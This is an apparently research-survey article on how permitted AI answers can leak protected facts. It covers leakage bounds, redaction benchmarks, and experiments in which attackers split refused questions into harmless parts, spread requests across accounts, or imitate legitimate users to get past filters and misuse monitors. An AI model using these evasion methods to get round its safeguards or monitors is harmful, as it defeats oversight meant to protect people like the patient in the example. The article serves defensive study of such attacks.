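A recipient learns nothing from an empty reply, because the mechanism sends empty replies at random, independently of the secret. This prevents refusals from giving the secret away. However, harmless questions also go unanswered wherever the operator uses the mechanism. Glukhov and colleagues prove that if empty replies have no value to honest users, the model keeps exactly the fraction t of its usefulness.

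The employer is again at even odds, and the assistant knows whether Ana has H. An uncensored answer leaks 0.5 bits, so under a limit of 0.05 bits the assistant can answer one question in ten. If the limit has to cover ten questions, each may leak only 0.005 bits, so the assistant can answer only one in a hundred.

Even then, the mechanism limits only the average leak, because when it does answer, it answers in full. With t at one in ten, an employer who asks ten times has a 65% chance of getting the diagnosis. A single answer that is truthful with probability 0.75 leaks as much on average as randomised response that answers 19% of the time. But randomised response makes the employer certain in those cases, whereas the unreliable answer never makes the employer more than 75% sure. A clinic that cares about the worst outcome for any one patient should prefer the unreliable answer, although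 a pharmacist should not.

### What honest users lose

Randomised response is only one design, so its cost doesn't show that a better censor would also be expensive. Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a limit on how much an honest user can learn from one answer under any censor that meets the bound ε:

U ≤ ε + min[ H(w | s) + L_permitted ]

U is the information the user gains about w, the thing they want to know. H(w | s) is the uncertainty about w that would remain for someone who knew s, the answer to the forbidden question. L_permitted is what the reply reveals in favour of permitted answers to that question. The minimum is over all forbidden questions and all starting beliefs in Φ.

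Suppose w is the clinic's opening hours. Knowing Ana's diagnosis doesn't make them any less uncertain, so H(w | s) is large and the limit has no effect. Now suppose w is whether Ana takes D, which a pharmacist wants to know, and patients take D exactly when they have H. Anyone who knew her diagnosis would know the answer, so H(w | s) is zero. The pharmacist can learn at most ε, plus whatever the reply reveals in favour of Ana being healthy.

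That last allowance is hard to use. To tell pharmacists which patients don't take D, the assistant has to reply differently about the patients who do, and the employer can notice the difference. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that making recipients more confident of a permitted answer may be difficult, depending on what they already believe.

### Limits on the number of questions

Since each answer leaks a little, the clinic might cap the number of questions. In the example with even odds, k answers can bring the odds to at most 3ᵏ to 1. To keep the employer's odds at or below 10 to 1, the clinic can allow two answers, which give at most 9 to 1, but not three.

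Making each answer less reliable allows more questions. If answers are truthful with probability 0.6, each one multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the employer needs nine agreeing answers to push the odds past 27 to 1. But a pharmacist who asks once gets a wrong answer 40% of the time.

People can get around such a limit by pooling answers, just as they can with separate logs. If the clinic allows one answer per account, no single account reaches odds above 3 to 1, but three colleagues who compare notes, or one person with three accounts, may reach 27 to 1. A limit per conversation is even weaker, because anyone can start a new conversation.

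The clinic could instead make every answer safe for the largest group it expects to collude. To keep the odds no higher than 3 to 1 when ten recipients pool their answers, each answer may multiply the odds by at most the tenth root of 3, or about 1.12. The assistant could then tell the truth with probability no more than about 0.53, barely better than a coin toss.

Reusing the same errors is a better defence. If the assistant picks a random answer once and gives it to everyone, asking again reveals nothing more, and the whole group stays at 3 to 1. This doesn't work when one colleague asks about Ana's drugs, another about her appointments and a third about her sick leave, unless the system recognises that all three questions bear on h and coordinates its errors. To do that, it needs a test of what the answers jointly imply.

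### Bits leaked per query

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, studied how the number of queries an attacker needs depends on how much of its output a model shows. They treat an attack as an attempt to learn some target T from what the attacker observes, Z. Their formula is

N ≥ log₂(1/δ) / I(Z; T)

where N is the number of queries, δ is the failure rate the attacker will accept, and I(Z; T) is the mutual information between one observation and the target. In words, divide the bits of confidence the attacker wants by the bits each query leaks. Doubling the leak halves the number of queries, while cutting the failure rate from 10% to 1% only doubles it.

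The formula is useful for this proportionality but not for exact numbers. When one perfectly reliable answer reveals a yes-or-no secret, the formula still requires about seven answers for a failure rate of 1%. It also overestimates the number needed in the example with even odds, where each answer carries 0.19 bits. For a failure rate of 5%, it requires at least 23 answers, but the majority of nine is already right 95% of the time. An operator who relied on the formula and allowed 20 questions would have allowed far too many.

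The experiments covered seven models and three kinds of attack:

- extracting the hidden instructions that a developer gives a model;
- getting a model to produce harmful text;
- recovering articles that the researchers had trained a model to forget.

Kaneko and Baldwin varied what the attacker could see. Attacks took about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the text of the answers. Adding the model's numerical scores for its choice of words (logits) cut this to about a hundred, and showing its full reasoning cut it to a few dozen.

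They estimated the leak per query with trained neural networks and plotted it against the number of queries an attack needed, using logarithmic scales. If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leak, the slope should be −1. For attacks that adjusted each query to the previous replies, the seven models' average slopes were between −0.97 and −1.03. Attacks that only rephrased a fixed set of requests needed far more queries and didn't follow this pattern, with slopes between −0.32 and 0.26. Making the models' word choices less random reduced the leak and raised the number of queries needed.

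This is good evidence that hiding scores and reasoning slows attackers down, but weaker evidence about implied disclosure. The attacks on hidden instructions and forgotten articles counted as successful only if the attacker obtained text closely matching the original, and the attacks seeking harmful text only if a classifier flagged the reply. In every case, the model had to produce the forbidden content. A recipient who combines permitted answers doesn't need the model to do that, so they may need fewer queries than these experiments suggest.

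### Useful answers that also help misusers

So far the recipient has been someone from whom the clinic wants to withhold information. But the operator often can't tell such people from the users it wants to serve. *Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (July 2026) proves a minimum on how much help misusers receive in that case.

The argument assumes dual use, meaning that every answer with some value for a legitimate purpose also has some value for a malicious one. It also assumes that a malicious user can copy any evidence a legitimate user gives, by sending the same request, claiming the same purpose and giving the same replies to any checks.

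Suppose a pharmacist wants to know whether a new medicine is safe for Ana, and an employer poses as a pharmacist to find out what she takes. The assistant has three possible answers, with values invented for illustration:

| Answer | Value to the pharmacist | Value to the employer |
|---|---|---|
| refusal | 0 | 0 |
| "The new medicine is safe with her current ones" | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| her full medication list | 1 | 1 |

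The paper defines the minimum help to misusers as

Γ(u) = min Σ_r μ(r) × M(r), over every mix μ with Σ_r μ(r) × B(r) ≥ u

where B(r) and M(r) are the values of answer r to a legitimate user and to a misuser, and μ(r) is how often the assistant gives it. In words, consider every way of mixing the answers that gives legitimate users an average value of at least u, and pick the one that helps misusers least.

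If the clinic wants an average value of 0.8 for pharmacists, it does best to give the safety check half the time and the full list half the time. The employer then gets 0.55. If the safety check weren't available, the clinic would have to give the full list 80% of the time, and the employer would get 0.8. Answers designed to serve the legitimate purpose while revealing less can therefore lower the minimum the employer gets.

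Better questioning can't reduce the value a misuser gets below Γ(u). Whatever checks the assistant makes, a misuser who behaves exactly like a legitimate user receives the same mix of answers. That mix is worth at least u to legitimate users, so by definition it is worth at least Γ(u) to the misuser. The assistant can achieve this minimum without asking anything, by drawing answers at random from the best mix. The paper concludes that a system can't combine useful answers, a guarantee that misusers get less than Γ(u), and access without a credential.

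The proof is short and sound, but how much it matters in practice depends on the size of Γ(u). Dual use guarantees only that the minimum is above zero, and for many questions it may be tiny. The values also measure how useful an answer is when it is released, not how likely or serious the resulting harm is, so a clinic might reasonably accept a minimum of 0.55 if hardly any employers pose as pharmacists.

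Attackers may also copy pharmacists imperfectly. If the best imitation differs from real pharmacists' behaviour by a total variation distance of δ, the minimum falls by at most δ. This distance is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any event. An imitation within 0.05 would leave the employer with at least 0.50. The paper cites evidence that attackers copy well, including a cyber-espionage campaign, reported by Anthropic in 2025, in which the attackers falsely claimed to work for a legitimate security organisation. It acknowledges that an operator would have to measure the distance for its own checks and attackers.

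#### Repeated sessions

The paper also proves that the minimums for each session add up, even if the system remembers all earlier sessions. If each of ten sessions has a minimum of 0.55, a misuser who copies legitimate behaviour throughout can get a total of 5.5. This total is exact, whereas the composition theorem of Glukhov and colleagues adds a correction when answers are connected.

The bound assumes that the help from each answer adds up, which is reasonable for someone collecting medication lists for many patients but not for someone seeking a single secret, since learning Ana's diagnosis a second time adds nothing. For an attacker who needs to succeed only once, the paper uses a different calculation. If each attempt has at least probability r of succeeding after earlier failures, the chance of success within N attempts is at least 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ. If r is 1%, the chance of success within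 a hundred attempts is at least 63%.

#### Credentials

To get below the minimum, the system needs evidence that misusers can't copy and that predicts how someone will use the answer. A pharmacy's login might qualify. The paper gives a condition that any such system must satisfy:

β + d + η ≥ Γ(u)

β is the most help that the operator will allow a misuser, d is how well the credential separates legitimate from malicious use, and η is the error in copying everything else. Suppose the clinic wants to cut the employer's 0.55 to 0.05 and assumes that the employer can copy all other behaviour perfectly. Then d must be at least 0.5. Given equal numbers of legitimate and malicious uses, this means the credential must allow the clinic to tell them apart at least 75% of the time. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee success, because it is necessary but not sufficient.

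Database censors have included this step from the beginning, because their policies specify what each user may not learn. The operator of a public chatbot usually knows much less about who is asking, although, according to the paper, OpenAI has begun requiring identity checks for access to some cybersecurity capabilities.

Giving the employer no help at all is harder, because the clinic would have to give useful answers only to people whose credentials are never used maliciously. A stolen login would break that condition, and so would a real pharmacist who passes Ana's medication list to her employer.

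## Experiments that combine many permitted answers

A bound on leakage describes what an ideal recipient could learn. How much a real recipient learns depends on how well they choose their questions and combine the answers. Researchers have tested this by having a language model play the recipient, which lets them repeat an attempt hundreds of times and measure what the recipient believed before and after it.

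### Working out the answer to a blocked question

Glukhov and colleagues published an early experiment of this kind at ICLR 2025, a machine-learning conference. A small model had to answer a question that filters would block. It broke the question into harmless parts, sent them to a larger model, and combined the answers.

The questions came from WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that stands in for dangerous knowledge. The researchers kept only those that at least one of two filter models flagged as unsafe: 126 in biology, 283 in chemistry and 335 in cybersecurity. The rest of the design was as follows:

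- The questioners were three small open models, two from Mistral and one from Meta's Llama family.
- The respondents were Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 72B and two models with extra defences. One of these had further training in refusal. The other had gone through "unlearning", which tries to remove dangerous knowledge from a model.
- Three filter models checked the questions, and two of them also checked the answers. If any filter objected, the questioner received nothing.
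- The questioner could ask at most six questions per item.

The researchers recorded the probability that the questioner gave to the correct option before and after each attempt, and scored the change with their leak measure. They left out items where the questioner was already about 97% sure of one option.

For comparison, the researchers adapted PAIR, an attack in which a model keeps rewording a single prompt until the respondent gives the forbidden answer. Combining harmless answers leaked more information on average than PAIR and triggered the filters less often. It also helped questioners correct answers they had first got wrong.

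An earlier version of the paper reports a smaller run with two questioners, one filter model and no cybersecurity questions. The leak columns show the mean and its standard error, and the last two show how many exchanges the filter flagged per item.

| Questioner and method | Leak, biology | Leak, chemistry | Flags, biology | Flags, chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, combined parts | 0.95 ± 0.22 | 0.48 ± 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
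| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 0.43 ± 0.12 | 0.32 ± 0.12 | 1.15 | 2.07 |
| Llama 8B, combined parts | 0.59 ± 0.09 | 0.38 ± 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Llama 8B, PAIR | 0.28 ± 0.06 | 0.16 ± 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.58 |

For scale, a questioner that started by guessing among four options and ended up certain would score 2 with base-2 logarithms, or 1.39 with natural logarithms. In this run, Glukhov and colleagues found a statistically significant advantage over PAIR in three of the four comparisons. The exception was Mistral on chemistry (p = 0.32).

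The choice of questions favours the combined method, because a filter had already flagged every item and PAIR had to get an answer to the same item past the filters. The result is good evidence that these filters respond to the wording of a question and miss its parts when they are asked separately. It is weaker evidence that combining parts is the better way to extract knowledge in general.

The method also worked against the respondent that had gone through unlearning, but that defence was uneven. Unlearning cut the respondent's own score on the biology questions from 82% to 44%, and on cybersecurity from 56% to 30%, close to guessing. Its chemistry score fell only from 64% to 54%, probably because the researchers used only biology and cybersecurity material for the unlearning.

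Many attempts failed, usually because the questioner split the question badly. Some of its sub-questions referred to code that the respondent had never seen. Others just repeated the original question. This happened most in chemistry, where many of the original questions ask for a single fact, such as a number, that doesn't follow from anything simpler. The logical proofs give reason to expect this, because a recipient can infer a secret only if other obtainable facts imply it.

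#### What a better score means

A questioner may score higher on a multiple-choice test and still be unable to use the answers, because the test only requires recognising the correct option. It is as if Ana's employer had a list of four conditions and knew that she had one of them.

The questioner may also have known part of the answer already. The leak measure allows for this by comparing the questioner's belief before and after the exchange, but the "before" figure comes from its immediate answer. Working through sub-questions gives a model more chance to reason and use what it already knows, so some of the measured gain might not come from the respondent.

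### Questions that models refuse to answer

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, raise a more basic objection to WMDP. They found that two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of its questions when asked directly, and that breaking the questions into parts lowered the score. A recipient using those models would have had no reason to ask indirectly. The objection is weaker for the ICLR experiment, where the filters would have blocked every item, but it suggests that the filters were blocking material that model developers were willing to release.

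Brown and colleagues therefore built a harder set. They had a model rewrite WMDP questions to be more clearly harmful, then kept a question only if

- several capable models that were willing to answer agreed on the answer;
- safety-trained models refused it;
- weak models usually got it wrong.

About 1% of the 4,800 candidate questions survived, leaving 50 on biology and some on cybersecurity. The attacker uses a strong model, which sometimes refuses, to answer harmless-looking parts of a question, and a weak model, which never refuses, to combine the answers. The table shows the percentage of the biology questions that the attacker answered correctly. "Best other attack" is the most successful of four methods that try to get the strong model to answer the whole question directly.

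| Strong model | Asked directly | Best other attack | Combined parts | Combined parts, improved version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1 | 19 | 45 | 51 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 47 | 42 | 46 |
| o3 | 31 | 57 | 52 | 69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65 | 89 | 79 | 82 |

Combining permitted answers helped most against GPT-5, which was the hardest of the models to attack in any other way. This would be expected if safety training mainly teaches a model to recognise harmful requests, since attackers gain more from avoiding such requests when the model is better at recognising them. Against Gemini, which answered most of the questions anyway, combining answers worked less well than the best direct attack.

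Splitting questions hurt performance on the WMDP questions that models answer freely, so the gain on the refused questions probably came from the strong model's answers rather than from extra reasoning. But the set of refused questions is small, so each one accounts for two percentage points, and the "correct" answers are those on which three models agreed, without an expert deciding. All the models in the table date from 2024 or 2025.

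### Are a model's answers closed under inference?

The experiments confirm that a language model's answers can imply information the model doesn't state. GPT-5 answered 48% of the harmless-looking parts of the questions but almost never answered the whole questions directly.

Programming tasks provide a cleaner example, because a program either works or doesn't. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) screened 491 synthetic cybersecurity tasks that commercial models refused outright. For 262 of them, a protected service supplied every part when asked for each separately, and the parts fitted together into a program that passed all its tests. A weaker model without safeguards had failed to write these programs alone. The service's answers weren't closed under inference, since they contained everything needed for the forbidden program but not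 the program itself. Withholding the program gave no protection, because the weaker model assembled it from the parts.

Those gaps come from refusals, but a model could also leave gaps by mistake. For instance, it could confirm that Ana takes D and that patients on D have H, then deny that she has H. None of these experiments measured how often models affirm what follows from their own statements.

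A censor can't rely on such lapses, because the employer can infer h without the model's help. If the model states a and a→h but denies h, the three answers can't all be true, and the employer has to decide which to reject. An employer who knows that the clinic censors diagnoses will probably reject the denial.

Inconsistency does more to protect Ana when it affects the premises. Suppose the model gets each of a and a→h right 90% of the time, with independent errors, so both are right 81% of the time. If the employer asks each question three times and takes the majority answer, both are right about 94% of the time. Repetition doesn't help if the model makes the same mistake every time, but the employer can often check a general fact like a→h in a leaflet.

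### Filters that read the whole history

Several groups have tested filters that read a user's history instead of a single request. These resemble the log-and-test censor, except that a language model's judgment replaces the logical test.

Sun and colleagues tested that judgment by itself by showing a model small sets of requests and asking whether each set was enough to complete a forbidden task. The model's AUC was 0.76, which means it had a 76% chance of scoring a randomly chosen complete set higher than a randomly chosen incomplete one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. To catch every complete set, the model would also have had to flag 48% of the incomplete ones.

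Brown and colleagues compared classifying single prompts with classifying users by several of their prompts together. Llama Guard 3, a standard filter, had an AUC of only 0.60 on single prompts that were parts of refused questions. Training it on examples of the attack raised this to 0.76. For each user, they then took the 30 or so prompts that the trained filter had scored as most suspicious and had a model classify them together. The trained filter's AUC rose only to 0.79, while that of Llama 3 70B, a larger model, rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

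The harmless users in this test asked about parts of ordinary WMDP questions, so they were harder to tell from attackers than most of the public would be. But false alarms rose sharply for every detector when attackers mixed a few harmful requests with many innocent ones. Keeping the most suspicious prompts also works only if the important ones look suspicious. In Ana's case, neither a nor a→h looks suspicious, so a busy user's record might omit both.

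#### Catching the attack at the right time

Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi report much higher detection rates in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026). They tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 transcripts of AI agents (models that use tools such as email). One part of the benchmark has 583 harmless tasks and 582 harmful tasks that are each split into three to thirteen requests. For each harmful task, they marked the stretch from the agent's first harmful commitment to the completion of the goal, and counted a monitor's first flag as well timed only if it fell within that stretch.

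The monitors in the table are based on Google's Gemma 4 and raised false alarms on at most 10% of harmless conversations. Pramod and colleagues chose the most favourable threshold for each column separately.

| What the monitor reads | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag well timed |
|---|---|---|
| the agent's current message only | 78% | 33% |
| the whole history, judging what the requests add up to | 96% | 17% |
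| the whole history, judging the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% |
| quotations that another step extracted from the history | 93% | 50% |

Access to the conversation history improved detection, but a monitor that read one message at a time still caught 78% of the harmful conversations. Most of them must therefore have contained at least one message that looked harmful by itself. Such conversations are easier to catch than a series of answers like a and a→h, so the detection rates probably overstate how well these monitors would detect information that permitted answers only imply.

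Nearly all the badly timed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that weren't harmful in themselves. Timing matters even more when protecting a secret. A log-and-test censor blocks exactly the answer that would complete the inference. A monitor that acts earlier withholds answers that were still safe, and one that acts later can't protect the secret because the recipient can't unlearn what they have read.

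In some transcripts, the agent refused at the first harmful step, so no harm occurred. With most of the models tested, monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged between 28% and 48% of these transcripts.

A false-alarm rate of 10% is also high for a public service. If one conversation in a thousand is harmful and the monitor catches 94% of those, about 99 of every 100 flagged conversations will be harmless. Pramod and colleagues note other limits. A single model wrote all the agents' messages and tool results that the researchers added to existing test material, and models decided where the harm began in the split tasks. Two models that labelled the same 40 transcripts chose exactly the same starting point in 67.5% of them.

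### Requests spread over several accounts

All these monitors depend on information about which requests belong together. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that standard monitors perform poorly when an attacker spreads requests over many accounts. The monitor it proposes groups each new request with similar ones from all users, and a model then checks whether the group looks like a coordinated attack. This monitor caught more of the attacks than a standard one and added little delay for most users.

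Sun and colleagues tested an adaptation of this design along with nine other policies, including having no defence. They used 91 of their programming tasks, which together need 365 separate functions, and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. A policy could deny at most 1% of these harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. Within those limits, the adapted monitor blocked nothing. This doesn't refute the original result, because Sun and colleagues deliberately surrounded each attack request with harmless requests for the same function.

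The table shows the results of the main test when attackers had one attempt at each function. An "exact record" means that the filter had information on precisely which function each request would supply, which no real filter has.

| Filter | Attacks that succeeded | Harmless requests denied |
|---|---|---|
| none | 100% | 0% |
| best realistic filter within the limits | 98% | 0.6% |
| exact record, kept separately for each account | 100% | 0% |
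| exact record, shared across all accounts | 0% | 22% |
| knows who will combine the answers | 0% | 0% |

A filter that keeps a separate exact record for each account misses an attack split across accounts, because no single account completes the task. If all accounts share one record, unrelated people's requests can together look like an attack. For example, if the clinic kept one log for everybody, a pharmacist who asked what Ana takes would prevent every later user from finding out what D is for.

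Reading the requests more carefully can't solve this. Sun and colleagues prove it by comparing two situations in which the service receives identical requests from identical accounts, but the people behind the accounts share their answers in only one. Any filter must therefore behave the same way in both. Also checking draft answers doesn't help, because a draft contains no information about who will share it. An attacker who divides the requests between two companies' models creates the same problem, since neither company has the other's log.

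They also work out what protection costs when attack requests look just like harmless ones. To stop a task, the filter has to block one of its functions, and it must then also block innocent people who ask for that function. The lowest possible rate of successful attacks is

1 − B/D

where B is the number of harmless requests the filter blocks on average and D is the number it would have to block to stop every task. Suppose each of the 365 functions has one harmless request. Stopping all 91 tasks then means blocking 91 harmless requests, or 25%. With the 11,393 harmless requests they actually collected, the figure is 17.5%.

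If innocent users have established accounts and attackers use new ones, a filter that distrusts new accounts can still stop every attack while denying about 0.8% of the harmless requests. But this works only if attackers get one attempt. Sun and colleagues calculate that the attackers' success rate rises to 37% if they can try each function twice, and to 92% with sixteen attempts. Attackers also learn which requests get through, while the service never finds out whether it blocked an attacker or an innocent user.

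On kinds of task new to the defences, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt against every policy within the limits. An operator worried about a catastrophic weapon might choose looser limits and accept denying 10% of harmless requests for the same functions. At that rate, the best filter let through 60% of attacks. Stopping them all would have meant denying 65% of those harmless requests.

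The results also depend on how many innocent people make the same requests as attackers, which the researchers had to assume because public data doesn't show it. With only one harmless request for each attack request, the best filter within the limits cut attackers' first-attempt success rate to 40%, though this rose to 84% with five attempts. In the clinic example, few people have an innocent reason to ask what Ana takes, so the clinic could block that answer without inconveniencing many of them. But many people ask what D is for, and almost all the users affected by blocking that answer would never have heard of her.

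## Experiments that infer facts from redacted text

A censor can alter an answer instead of refusing it. Suppose the clinic's assistant drafts a letter about Ana, and the filter deletes every mention of H before the letter goes out. Unlike the recipients in the earlier experiments, her employer can't ask the assistant further questions and has only the remaining text. If the letter still says that Ana takes D, the employer may be able to infer H from that.

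Researchers measure this risk by removing information from a text and checking whether a reader, usually a language model, can still infer it. They have tried removing it by deleting words, replacing details with vaguer ones, and rewriting the text after a model has tried to infer the information.

### Deleting names and sensitive words

*RedacBench* (Jeon, Kim and Shin, 2026) measured how well eleven language models redact a text under a written policy. The 514 texts are 342 emails from the energy company Enron, 136 emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US Secretary of State, and 36 student essays. The 187 policies range from hiding instructors' names to hiding business strategy.

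The researchers broke the texts into 8,053 propositions, the smallest facts that a reader can infer, including implied ones. For instance, if a writer mentions attending a meeting at a company, one proposition might be that the writer is affiliated with it. After each redaction, another model (GPT-4.1-mini) judged which propositions still followed from the text. *Security* is the share of protected propositions that no longer follow, and *utility* is the share of permitted ones that still do.

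When the models masked sensitive words, security was only 36% to 52%, while utility was 73% to 85%. One email shows why so much identifying information survives. In it, an Enron manager recommends an employee for an award. Masking removes the names but leaves in that the employee held the scheduling group together for about two months, working seven days a week, while a colleague was on leave. Anyone in the office at the time could probably name the employee.

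Tools that look for identifiers do even worse when the secret isn't an identifier. Grötzner and Tippe (2026), in *Operationalizing the Motivated Intruder*, tested Microsoft's Presidio, which finds names, card numbers and similar items mainly by their form. Trade secrets have no standard form, and Presidio neutralised less than 5% of the trade-secret risks in the test prompts.

### Replacing details with vaguer ones

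Generalising keeps a statement but makes it less specific, so "Ana takes D" might become "Ana takes medication". This works only if the editor knows which detail reveals the secret, and people often don't know.

In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) surveyed 240 US adults using 32 short synthetic comments. From each comment, a language model could infer one of eight kinds of fact about the invented writer, such as age, occupation or place of birth. Participants saw four comments each and rated how likely a model was to infer each kind. They recognised the inferable fact 48% of the time, compared with 40% for random ratings. They did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%), and frequent chatbot users did no better than others.

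The researchers then told participants what a model could infer and asked them to rewrite the comment to prevent it. They gave ChatGPT the same task. They also ran Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information and replaces it with either a placeholder or a more general phrase. A rewrite succeeded if a model could no longer infer the fact:

| Who rewrote the comment | Successful rewrites |
|---|---|
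| ChatGPT | 50% |
| participants | 28% |
| Rescriber, using placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, using general phrases | 12% |

Rescriber's figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it found something to change. Across all comments, its success rates were about 19% and 9%. Its designers built it to remove explicit identifiers, so this was a hard test.

The failures show that a vaguer phrase can still carry a clue. In a comment about travel photos taken by "my wife", Rescriber's placeholder hid that the writer was married. When the phrase was changed to "a family member", the model still inferred the marriage because people with families are often married. Another comment described the ghost of an executed monarch in the ornate halls of Munich's Residenz. ChatGPT changed the building to "a famous palace" but left the other clues, which still pointed to Munich. A participant hid the location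 by changing the monarch to a man and leaving out the palace and the word "ornate".

Wang and colleagues also classified 124 of the participants' rewrites by method. Paraphrasing was the most common method but succeeded only 37% of the time, compared with 63% for deleting the clue, 67% for generalising it and 71% for adding ambiguity. These rates overstate how often rewrites succeeded overall, because the researchers aimed to pick equal numbers of successes and failures. They are still useful for comparing methods, although the figure for ambiguity is based on only 14 rewrites.

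The successful rewrites usually stayed close to the originals on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning. That measure can miss details that matter to a reader. For example, removing Munich from a ghost story leaves the story almost unchanged, but it no longer helps someone planning a visit to the city.

*Putting Privacy to the Test* (2026) reports that members of a research group attacked the data from one of the group's own studies. When the data was only minimally anonymised, they found the full names of four participants. The group then made the demographic details coarser and separated them from the rest of the data, after which the attackers could make only uncertain guesses. As a result, nobody using the released data can study how performance varied with those details.

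### Rewriting after a trial inference

Because people overlook clues, a system can have a model try to infer the protected facts from the text before anyone receives it. If the model succeeds, the system rewrites whatever made the inference possible.

*Truthful Text Sanitization Guided by Inference Attacks* (2024) applies the idea to individual details. A model proposes true replacements for a detail, ranks them from specific to vague, and tries to infer the secret from each. The system keeps the most informative replacement for which this inference fails. For "Ana takes D", the candidates might include "Ana takes a daily tablet" and "Ana takes medication". The system would choose the first if the model couldn't infer H from it.

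Jeon and colleagues tested a related method, adapted from *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers*. A model lists everything in the text that breaks the policy, explains why, and then generalises those parts. It can repeat both steps on its own output. The table gives security first and utility second, in per cent:

| Model | Masking | One rewrite | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.4 / 82.0 | 68.2 / 55.1 | 77.0 / 44.4 |
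| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.6 / 78.3 | 59.5 / 68.6 | 68.5 / 55.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.8 / 75.8 | 63.4 / 57.2 | 80.9 / 37.6 |

Rewriting hid far more protected information than masking, but GPT-5-mini's second rewrite, the most secure result in the table, kept barely a third of the permitted facts. Some loss is unavoidable because permitted facts can imply protected ones, but the models also deleted more than they had to. One version that the researchers redacted by hand scored 69.8% for security and 66.0% for utility, both higher than a single rewrite by GPT-4.1. Having built the benchmark may have helped the researchers.

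ChatGPT's 50% in the survey also came partly from trial inference, since the researchers had told it what a model could infer. But ChatGPT didn't test its rewrites with a second attempt at inference, which would have shown that "a famous palace" still pointed to Munich.

Chatbots often send an answer while still writing it, which makes this kind of check harder. When Jeon and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano redact texts piece by piece, security fell from 64.1% to 55.2%, because the model processed early details before the later ones that made them revealing. Rewriting can also introduce errors. About 3% of the facts in texts rewritten by GPT-4.1 had no basis in the original.

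#### Hiding the person instead of the fact

Grötzner and Tippe use trial inference to protect prompts that people send to an outside chatbot. Their gateway applies the motivated intruder test, which the UK's data protection regulator uses to judge whether data is anonymous. The test is whether someone who wanted to identify a person from the data would be likely to succeed.

A model follows a codebook that the researchers derived from EU data protection law and German trade-secret law. It removes sensitive details that the request doesn't need, replaces others with consistent fictions, and generalises the rest, deleting a detail only as a last resort. It then checks whether the remaining details still identify anyone in combination. The aim is a description that could fit at least five real people or organisations, but the model only estimates how many it fits.

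On 127 test prompts, the gateway neutralised 90% of the trade-secret risks. That took a lot of computation, and Grötzner and Tippe found that success rose almost in step with the length of the model's reasoning. The small models they tried on consumer hardware couldn't apply the codebook reliably, so the researchers used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to stand in for a future local model. Rewriting also made some technical requests useless. For example, someone can't get help with a company's own error code without giving the code.

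The gateway protects identities and deliberately lets other facts through. A prompt may reveal that somebody has H, as long as nobody can tell who. This would work for a doctor asking a chatbot for advice about Ana, but it wouldn't protect her in a letter to her employer, who already knows who the letter is about.

#### Models that edit their own answers

*Beyond Refusal* (Suleymanov, Rajabov and colleagues, 2026) tested SemSIEdit on 13 models. In this loop, an evaluator marks sensitive passages in a draft answer and an editor rewrites them, up to three times. The questions were designed to draw out private attributes, damaging claims or dangerous misinformation. GPT-5 judged whether each final answer contained any of these, and a model also scored each answer's usefulness out of 10.

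| | No protection | Safety instructions only | Instructions and editing loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with sensitive content | 78% | 55% | 51% |
| Usefulness | 6.04 | 5.55 | 5.45 |

Suleymanov and colleagues report that SemSIEdit cut leakage by 34.6% and usefulness by 9.8%. Most of the reduction in leakage came from the instructions that produced the first draft. Editing removed only another four percentage points, and the editing loop took two to four times as much computation as an ordinary answer. Editing helped GPT-5 more, cutting its leakage from 37% to 28%, but raised leakage from the smaller Llama 3.3 8B from 23% to 27%.

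The instructions also account for most of the lost detail. They shortened Llama 3.3 70B's average answer from 1,479 characters to 436 before any editing, and the loop then cut it only to 394.

### What counts as a successful inference

These scores depend heavily on who judges the result. Jeon and colleagues asked several models to judge the same texts, all redacted by GPT-4.1. The table again gives security first and utility second:

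| Judge | Masking | Two rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.6 / 36.8 | 96.6 / 18.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.2 / 41.5 | 91.5 / 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 36.4 / 82.0 | 77.0 / 44.4 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 31.8 / 86.4 | 48.8 / 77.6 |

More capable judges rated the redacted texts as more secure, although they might be expected to infer more from them. This is probably because they applied their instructions more strictly. Judges were told to accept a proposition only if the text stated or necessarily implied it, and to use no outside knowledge. The stronger models may even have rejected some propositions that they would also have rejected when given the original text, in which case the redaction is wrongly credited with hiding them.

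The benchmark therefore comes close to testing whether a text logically implies *h*. Ana's employer knows what D is for and accepts likely conclusions, so they could recover facts that GPT-5 counted as hidden. All the judges agreed that two rewrites hid more than masking did, which makes that finding much more reliable than any of the percentages.

Jeon and colleagues call their results a practical lower bound on security because, they argue, real risk is much lower if a strong model can't infer the secret. But the security scores are better read as an upper bound, since a successful attack proves that the text leaks, and a different attacker or set of instructions might succeed where this one failed.

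SemSIEdit's measure provides less evidence about inference. GPT-5 checked the final answers for sensitive content but didn't try to recover what the editor had removed, so an answer that contained *a* and *a→h* could pass if it left out *h*. GPT-5's judgments of visible content seem fairly reliable, since human raters fully agreed with them on 77% of the unprotected answers and 91% of the edited ones.

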